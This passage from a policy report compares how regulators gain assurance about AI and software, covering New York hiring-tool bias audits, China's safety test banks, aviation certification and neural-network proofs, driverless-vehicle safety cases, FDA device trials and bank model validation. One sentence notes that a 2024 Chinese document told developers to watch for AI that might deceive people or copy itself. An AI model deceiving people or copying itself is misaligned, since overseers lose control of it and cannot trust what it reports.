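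Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports that employers and vendors had posted by November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This share is easier to reconcile with the earlier figure given that each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to count the audit.

The larger study also found that a prescribed calculation can leave auditors a lot of freedom. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't be higher than 1, because the denominator is always the highest group's rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had used a different comparison group. Some audits relied on invented test data, including randomly generated scores that provide no information about the tool.

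Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all of those applicants belonged to one group, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they made the more plausible assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves considerable doubt about the published figures.

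The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

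The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the Comptroller's 17 problems were all among companies that had visibly tried to comply. Finding problems at other companies would take active investigation. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources, or to study why it receives so few complaints.

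### Whether a regulator should fix the test and the pass mark

State auditors could find what the city had missed because the rule specifies what a published audit must contain. Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, an official reading the hiring company's file would first have to argue about whether the company had chosen a suitable metric. Requiring every auditor to calculate bias the same way also made it possible to compare 116 audits. If an authority sets the pass mark, a developer can't pick a lenient one after seeing how its product performs.

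Under the Chinese standard, though, the developer writes the questions. The standard controls the number of questions and the subjects they cover but not their difficulty, so if two services both score 93%, one may have faced a much harder test than the other. A company that writes unusually probing questions makes its own product look worse.

The developer may also train the model on the test questions. The Chinese standard suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to improve the model, and then testing the model again. Developers ought to fix the failures they find, but nothing in the standard requires the official sample to exclude questions used in training. A developer could train on all 2,000 questions in its bank, draw 1,000 of them for the test and score 99%, while the model still gave bad answers to the same questions in different words. The appendix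 calls for monthly updates to the bank, which help only if the new questions differ in substance from the old ones. An authority could do better by writing its own questions and keeping them secret, as examination boards do.

A fixed test also directs effort towards what it measures. The New York calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and it doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good candidates. A tool that ranked people at random would be useless to the employer, but its impact ratios would be close to 1 in a large audit. China's 2024 document included an instruction for developers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but no test for any of these. The 2025 standard omits the instruction.

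Pass marks also create poor incentives near the cut-off. Under the Chinese standard, a developer whose service scores 91% gains nothing by raising the score to 99%, while one at 89% has an incentive to look for easier questions. *Null Compliance* cites older research finding that measurements become less reliable as people use them to make decisions. The EU rules have an advantage here because they require developers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, even after meeting their own thresholds.

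New York has the same problem even though it set no pass mark. Lawyers and employers already know the four-fifths rule, so 0.8 works as an unofficial mark, and the law gives an employer whose tool falls below it a reason to hide the result. *Null Compliance* suggests that a better law could set a minimum ratio, even if the figure were arbitrary and blunt. This would at least give employers a reason to fix or abandon the worst tools. But if employers still decided whether the law applied to them, a minimum would also give those with bad tools a stronger reason to claim that it didn't. The city would first need to define the law's scope by what a tool does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result.

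## Aircraft and road vehicles: failure rates, proofs and safety cases

Aviation regulators set a much stricter limit than China's 90% pass mark. A failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For the aircraft's software, they ask for evidence of careful engineering and sometimes accept a mathematical proof, but they don't ask anyone to show that the software meets this limit. Road regulators have recently taken a different approach to self-driving vehicles, in which the manufacturer argues that its vehicle is safe and an authority examines the argument.

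### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The target comes from accident statistics. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, so the limit for each is 10⁻⁷/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

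Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs and fail on the same inputs. Testing can't establish the rate either, because the tests would have to run for hundreds of thousands of years.

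DO-178C, the standard that US and European regulators both accept for aircraft software, doesn't assign software a failure rate. The developer works out how bad the consequences of a software error could be, and has to meet more objectives when those consequences are worse.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Limit for such a failure, per flight hour | Objectives for the software | What the tests must exercise |
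|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No calculation needed | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | None | 0 | Nothing |

The limits apply to the aircraft's systems, and the objectives apply to the software inside them. To meet the objectives, the developer writes down requirements, traces each one to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and reviews the results. At the higher levels, someone independent must do many of these checks. The aviation authority, or a specialist acting for it, then examines the records.

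The last column of the table concerns structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. Suppose reverse thrust should deploy only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. One test with both conditions true runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the thrust doesn't deploy. Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground and one with only the lever pulled. Together, these tests show that each condition affects the outcome by itself.

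Software that passes meets its requirements, as far as reviews and tests can show, but the requirements themselves may be wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor on each aircraft. The software did what Boeing had specified, and Boeing had rated a malfunction of it as less than catastrophic.

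Neural networks don't fit this scheme. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that DO-178C assumes engineers have specified the behavior explicitly, but a network learns its behavior from data. Nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight. Structural coverage also becomes useless, because every input passes through all the neurons, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

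### What a proof about a neural network looks like

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer replace some reviews and tests with formal methods, which are mathematical analyses of the design or code. On the A380, Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units with proofs. A proof can cover far more cases than testing can. For example, a function with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, but an analyst may be able to prove in a few lines that it never divides by zero.

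DO-333 permits proofs but doesn't require them. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when the property could fail. The developer must justify every assumption and still run some tests on the real computer, because the proof is about a mathematical model of the program.

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied this kind of proof to neural networks from an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original system looks up its advice in a large table, and engineers had trained 45 small networks to approximate that table using much less memory. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the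 advice with the lowest score.

One property was that the system should never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the drone, with both aircraft moving fast. A tester could try a million points in this region and still miss one that violates the property. The researchers' program, Reluplex, instead searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds for every point in the region.

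It can do this because each neuron in these networks computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The neuron either outputs zero or passes z on unchanged, and in both cases the calculation is linear and easy to analyze. A tiny network shows the method:

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a), where a and b are between 0 and 1.

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1. Each term is at most 1, so adding the two limits proves only that y ≤ 2. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If a ≥ b, the second term is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first term is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The cases cover every input, so the property holds.

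An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a neuron into cases only when it has to. But Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect the worst cases to take exponentially longer as networks grow. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Reluplex also found counterexamples, which showed that some of the networks violated a property their designers wanted.

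Even a complete set of these proofs would have covered only ten properties. The proofs rule out particular bad advice in particular situations, which is much less than proving that two aircraft never collide.

### Larger networks, narrower properties

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition in which researchers now compare their tools. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu problems and allows 116 seconds for each. In earlier years, the leading tools had already solved nearly all of them within about that time. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on each neuron's output, as in the step that gave y ≤ 2, and splits cases where those limits are too loose, processing many cases at once on a graphics processor.

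The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The properties to be proved are narrower, though. Tools have to show that an image classifier gives the same answer when someone slightly changes one photo, in some problems by altering a single pixel, and the proof doesn't cover other photos.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's two image transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the researchers simplified them to make proofs feasible. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The small transformers also classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Proving that one of them gives a stable answer for a particular image doesn't make it accurate on others.

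The competition has two networks for language, with about 4,000 parameters each. One helps a chatbot recognize when someone is asking whether it is human. A separate language model first turns the question and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The tool then tries to prove that the small network correctly classifies every point in the smallest box containing those lists. The proof does not cover the language model, and a user may word the question in a way that produces numbers outside the box.

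The proving tools can have bugs too. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The competition therefore includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round at every step, so a network very close to a limit may behave differently from the one in the proof.

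AI now writes some of these tools. Two researchers built vibecheck, the program that came second, in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who wanted to use such a tool instead of certification tests would have to show that the tool was reliable. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, exempts tools whose output somebody fully and independently verifies.

### A lookup table for the network's mistakes

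Another approach is to find the network's mistakes and store the right answers separately. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, using simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. Even a heavily reduced ACAS Xu table takes up more than two gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

The researchers trained a network on the table and ran it on every entry. The selected designs got at least 97% of the entries right, and the researchers put the ones they got wrong into a small lookup table, the "safety net". In flight, the system checks this small table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The network and safety net together need almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal advice, and more than ten times less for vertical advice.

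The system's advice is now certain to match the original table in every situation the table lists. This guarantee is deterministic even though the system contains a neural network, and it holds however poorly the network performs, because a worse network only needs a larger safety net. But the check covers only the listed points, and real aircraft also fly at distances and angles between them. An earlier study used formal tools to check 304,000 whole regions, though only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

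The method also needs an existing table of right answers, and if the table's advice is bad, the combined system will reproduce it. There is no such table for recognizing pedestrians or answering questions in English, so developers of those systems can't list all the mistakes in advance.

### Aviation's new rules for machine learning

EASA proposed its first general rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also published a draft that extends its technical guidance to advanced automation, in which there may be no person present during the operation.

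Under the proposal, developers would define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They would also test its performance and robustness and monitor it in service. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be. It would also bar safety-related systems from learning in operation, so the certified model would change only when the developer makes a controlled update.

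The guidance also calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", in the words of Bezzecchi and colleagues. Such a bound is an upper limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its evaluation data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound. A developer who tests a finished model on 10,000 independent cases can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate. More refined bounds can be tighter, but a margin of 1.2 percentage points is far larger than aviation's target of one in a billion.

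This helps explain why regulators are starting with functions where an error matters less. EASA has said it will at first accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a process standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, whose first version covers only levels C and D. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comments in August 2025, and at the time the committee planned to release the standard in mid-2026. The committee hasn't agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

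The draft standard keeps the existing process for the software that runs the model and adds one for developing the model itself, from collecting data to verifying the trained network. The US regulator, the FAA, worries that this focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

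The FAA's first example was a small network, built by Collins Aerospace, that recommends cruising altitudes. The company agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be acceptable and submitted its design, details of the training data and test results. The function is only at level D, and a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation.

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the 2026 amendment adds a paragraph to seven articles of the EU's main aviation regulation. When the Commission adopts rules on AI safety components under those articles, the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and accuracy "shall be taken into account". The EU says this should not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and assessment procedures. EASA's rules, once finished, will therefore determine what evidence a developer must produce.

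### Safety cases for self-driving vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

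By early December, neither text had changed what manufacturers must do. A new UN Regulation takes effect six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, unless more than a fifth of them object, so this one can't be in force before late December 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to implement the Global Technical Regulation through its own rules.

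GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what a manufacturer must provide under the global text:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's arrangements for finding and controlling hazards
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the system can do the whole job of driving safely
- monitoring and reports once the vehicles are in use.

The safety management system must cover the vehicle's whole life and must be audited (UN News (2026)). An auditor might ask who can stop a software release, or trace a near miss through the company's files to see whether engineers found the cause. The audit provides evidence about process, much like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but the manufacturer must also supply evidence about the vehicle. If some of that evidence comes from simulation, the manufacturer must show that the simulation is credible, for example by comparing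 simulated braking distances with measured ones.

The January draft required the system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A car that runs a red light clearly fails this standard, but it is less clear how many crashes a competent and careful driver would have in a million hours. The co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring.

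The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, give an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, for bringing a system to market. The limit is based on accident data for cars, lorries and buses. A manufacturer can use another measure if it shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

This limit is 100 times higher than the one for aircraft, but it covers deaths from all causes together, while the aviation target applies to each failure separately. For an aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures, the targets also add up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, although one airliner accident can kill hundreds of people.

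As with the American death rate, test-driving alone can't show this before launch, because a hundred cars would have to drive for 34 years without a death. A commercial fleet of 10,000 could show it in about four months, but the public would already be sharing the road with those cars. So before launch the manufacturer has to rely on an argument that combines many smaller pieces of evidence, which can later be checked against the operating record.

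UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case should contain. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider, and requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe road tests with pass marks. An assessor who finds that a safety case conforms has judged its argument to be complete and well supported, but the argument may still rest on a false assumption.

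### A short safety case

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on one city route, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 30 km/h. In part of its safety case, the company claims that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk to people who step into the road at least 15 metres ahead of it.

The shuttle has two ways to detect a person. A neural network analyzes camera images, and a laser scanner with conventional software triggers the brakes when it detects any solid object in the shuttle's path. The company argues that the shuttle will avoid a collision if it can stop in time and at least one of the two systems detects the person.

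| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shuttle can stop within 15 metres | Calculation and track tests |
| The camera system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people | 2,995 independent trials without a miss |
| The scanner misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people | Another 2,995 trials; reviews of the software |
| The two systems seldom miss the same person | Engineering analysis of what could defeat both |

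The first claim is easy to check. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the shuttle travels 4.2 metres during a half-second delay before braking. If it then slows by six metres per second every second, it stops after another 5.8 metres, or about ten metres in total.

The last claim is the weak one. If the two systems fail independently, both will miss about one person in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if the scanner also misses one in ten of the people the camera system misses, the rate is one in 10,000. Suppose someone steps out once every 100 hours. The first rate would mean one collision in 100 million hours, comfortably within the EU's indicative limit even if every collision were fatal. The second would mean one in a million hours, which would exceed the limit unless fewer than a tenth of the collisions were fatal. Other kinds of accident would also count towards the limit.

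The company can't settle this by testing, because it would need about three million trials to show a joint failure rate of one in a million. It can argue that low sun may blind the camera but usually not the scanner, which supplies its own light. A critic could reply that neither can see a child behind a parked van. The company might then make the shuttle slow to 15 km/h beside parked vehicles, where it can stop in about 3.5 metres, and add that limit to its argument. The critic would have had more trouble finding the gap without a written argument.

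Under UL 4600, the company should also choose indicators that would show after launch if a claim is false. In this example, the company could count how often the scanner brakes for someone the camera system missed. If this happens more than once in 1,000 encounters over a long period, the second claim is probably false and the company has to revise its case, even if nobody has been hurt.

### Proofs, safeguards and learned components

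Neither sector requires a deterministic guarantee of how a learned component behaves. Aviation regulators mostly limit the harm the component could do by keeping it out of the most critical functions and leaving a pilot in charge. Road regulators allow learned components in functions where a mistake can kill someone, and ask the manufacturer to justify that use with a safety case.

Conventional safeguards can make up for some of the missing proof. The shuttle's developer could prove that the braking software commands a stop whenever the scanner detects an object within a certain distance, regardless of what the neural network does. The proof would not show that the scanner detects every child, so the developer would still need statistical evidence about the scanner.

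A safeguard also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. A shuttle at 30 km/h can usually stop, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a drifting plastic bag may cause a crash, and an airliner can't stop in the air. If the developer makes the safeguard less sensitive to avoid false alarms, it will miss more real dangers. EASA doesn't let a developer treat a learned component as less critical just because it is part of a larger system, so adding a safeguard doesn't automatically reduce the evidence required about that component.

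## Medical devices and bank models: clinical trials and independent validation

An AI system that detects a disease can be useful even if it misses one in eight patients who have it. A trial with a few hundred patients can measure an error rate that high, whereas no practical test could confirm aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. US medical regulators can therefore ask for direct measurements on patients, although they often accept weaker evidence. Banks also use models whose errors are common enough to count, such as models that predict which borrowers will default. Bank regulators mostly leave banks to measure these errors themselves and expect them to have qualified people challenge each important model.

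### "Reasonable assurance" and the lighter route

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including diagnostic software. The legal standard is "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. The code sets no numerical threshold for either. eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2026) still included this section in July.

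The FDA may rely only on "valid scientific evidence", which excludes isolated case reports and unsupported opinions. Evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled studies, unless the agency decides that other evidence is enough. Such a study needs a written protocol, a way of choosing participants that limits bias, and a comparison that lets researchers measure the effect. The device must also be standardized, so a developer can't keep improving an AI model during the trial.

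How much evidence a device developer must produce depends on the route to market. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the developer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on comparison to an existing device. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no equivalent on the market. If an equivalent exists, the developer can use the 510(k) route and show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate. The FDA reviews performance data in every case, but a 510(k) submission includes clinical data only "as appropriate".

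Nearly all AI medical devices take the FDA's 510(k) route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports that 903 AI devices were on the FDA's list in August 2024. Of these, 877 had come through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

Small losses can add up under a comparative standard. Suppose the FDA treated a new detector as equivalent if its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, was at most two percentage points below its predicate's. After five generations, a detector could be ten points less sensitive than the original. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, similarly criticize the route for passing gaps in evidence from one device to the next.

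In the FDA's defence, the average 510(k) submission is now over 1,000 pages long, and the agency has stopped developers from using 1,758 older devices as predicates. It also points out that companies recall fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year for the more serious faults. That figure is less reassuring for diagnostic software, because somebody must notice a fault before a recall, and a patient whose disease the software missed may not find out for years.

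### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of US patients have their eyes examined as often as they should. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that reads photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

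*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. IDx, the developer, paid for it, and the FDA advised on the targets and statistics. Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A professional photographer then took a more detailed set, which experts at a specialist reading centre graded without seeing the software's results.

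The trial produced usable results for 819 people. The experts found more-than-mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and IDx-DR detected 173 of those cases. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a share known as the test's specificity.

| Measure | Target | The trial had to rule out | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | Below 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | Below 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

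These official results differ slightly from the raw percentages of 87.4% and 89.5%. The sites had recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and the statisticians adjusted the specificity to account for this.

Both results beat their targets, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial didn't show with 95% confidence that IDx-DR detects at least 85% of cases. It only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, and it did. With 198 cases, the software needed to detect about 161 to rule that out, and about 179 to put the whole interval above 85%. A detector with a true sensitivity of 80% would have detected at least 161 cases about one time in three.

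### Why the thresholds came first

Suppose a detector gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the developer chooses the cut-off for "diseased" after seeing the results. A lower cut-off catches more cases but sends more healthy people to a specialist. The developer could try every cut-off and report one that met both targets, even if it met them only by luck in that group of patients.

Abràmoff and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the cut-off and both targets in advance. An outside firm locked the software, held the results, and denied IDx access to both until the data were final. Nobody analyzed the results partway through, so the company couldn't stop the trial when they happened to look good.

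As with the EU's thresholds for high-risk AI, a developer that already knows its results can pick a target it is sure to meet. IDx had reason to be confident, because an almost identical version of its software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Sensitivity was about ten points lower in the clinics, where beginners took the photographs and the experts graded images covering more than twice as much of the retina as those the software analyzed. A developer can miss a target it thought was safe when the test conditions are new, so passing such a test is more informative.

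Missing results can also make a device look more accurate than it is. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 people. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target but still high enough to rule out 75%. Another 33 people got no diagnosis because the software rejected their photographs, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as misses gives a raw sensitivity of 83%. Clinics are instructed to retest or refer such patients, so a clinic that does this would still catch them. A later study, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, also found lower sensitivity and specificity when it counted patients without a usable image.

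The share of positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, 173 of the 238 people whom IDx-DR flagged (73%) had the disease. In a clinic where 10% of patients had it, only about half of the positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

The trial measured agreement with experts, and nobody followed the patients to see whether fewer of them went blind. There is good evidence that early treatment saves sight, so a benefit is likely, but only for patients who go to the specialist after a positive result.

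### What the FDA asks of AI devices now

The IDx-DR decision also set rules for later devices of the same kind, which can use IDx-DR as their predicate. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the rules. Developers must report sensitivity, specificity, the share of positive results that are correct and the share of negative results that are correct, with a confidence interval for each. They must test the device under realistic conditions and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. They can't treat several images from one patient as independent without a good reason. The rules set no minimum sensitivity, so the FDA still has to judge whether a result is good enough.

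The FDA's fullest guidance on AI devices in general is a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It recommends that developers test on data independent of the training data, ideally from different clinical sites, and report results for subgroups such as women, older patients and ethnic groups. For example, a detector's overall sensitivity of 87% could hide a sensitivity of 90% in white patients and 75% in Black patients. According to HLC's *AI as health care*, the FDA also increasingly expects developers to monitor performance after sale, in case it deteriorates.

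These recommendations aren't binding. The FDA marks the draft "Not for implementation", and it put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. A developer can depart from the draft, but a reviewer may still ask for the data it recommends.

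FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a developer can get future changes authorized together with the original device. The developer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, explains how they will be tested, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

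Suppose a company wants to retrain its eye-disease detector every six months. Its plan could allow a new version's release only if it reaches a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90% on images from 1,000 new patients, with no subgroup below 80% on either. Clinics can have a version that meets those conditions immediately, but the company has to go back to the FDA if it wants the software to detect glaucoma as well. The plan should keep the minimums fixed, because comparing each version only with the previous one would let small losses accumulate, as can happen when devices are compared with their predicates.

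A generative model that writes free text is harder to fit into this system because its answers may not be simply right or wrong. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should assess devices that use such models, before and after sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's approach of grading risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that explains a leaflet to a patient would rank low on both, while software that orders treatment by itself would rank high.

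### How much evidence authorized devices have

Few AI devices have public evidence as strong as IDx-DR's. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 (2.5%) to registered clinical trials. They describe these trials as prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, but classify four of the 34 as retrospective. Twelve devices had results on the public trial register, and twelve had peer-reviewed publications. Only three had trials whose main measure was an outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

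The count probably misses some studies, because it relied on trial numbers in the FDA's public summaries and on automated literature searches. Windecker and colleagues found more by reading the summaries of the 903 earlier devices. According to the summaries, 505 devices (56%) had a clinical performance study and 218 had none. Only 53 of the studies were clearly prospective, including 12 randomized trials, and about half had no stated design. Fewer than 30% reported results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

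If software only sharpens a scan that a radiologist then reads, a test of image quality may be enough, without a trial that counts deaths. A lack of evidence about patient outcomes is more worrying for software that changes which patients get treatment, because an accurate warning doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it or have no useful response.

Recall data weakly suggest that clinical studies catch some problems early. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But companies recalled devices that included hardware far more often than pure software, whether or not the devices had a clinical study. A statistical model that adjusted for such differences estimated that a typical device with no reported safety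 problems had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% risk with one. Both estimates were very uncertain, so the paper doesn't show that better evidence prevents recalls.

### How banks validate a model

A bank can lose a lot of money by lending based on a bad model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, joint guidance on this risk. Its main idea was "effective challenge", meaning that capable people other than a model's developers should look for the model's faults and be able to get them fixed. This depended on the challengers' "incentives, competence, and influence", according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

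The challengers validate the model in three ways. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which borrowers will default.

Validators first examine a bank model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions and data. If all the data came from years of falling unemployment, none of it came from a recession, so a validator should ask what the model would predict in one.

Validators then compare the model's forecasts with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. Suppose the model predicted that 2% of 10,000 borrowers would default, or about 200, and 260 did. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 30, so the model would clearly be wrong. But one factory closure can cause many defaults at once, and the validator has to work out whether the extra defaults came from a flaw in the model or from the local economy.

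Finally, they monitor the model in use. Defaults can take years to appear, but other warning signs come sooner. For example, if the bank starts taking applications through an app and the average applicant is suddenly ten years younger, the validator can question the model's forecasts before anyone has missed a payment.

Banks have better outcome data than most users of AI because they learn which borrowers repaid. But like employers, they don't learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

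### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. Challengers still need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes.

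The new guidance, which is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, leaves more to the bank's judgment. It sets no fixed interval for revalidating a model. Validation should generally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start using a model earlier if it takes precautions, such as limiting which decisions it uses the model for. If a vendor won't reveal its code or data, the bank should still find out what it can about the design and check the model's results.

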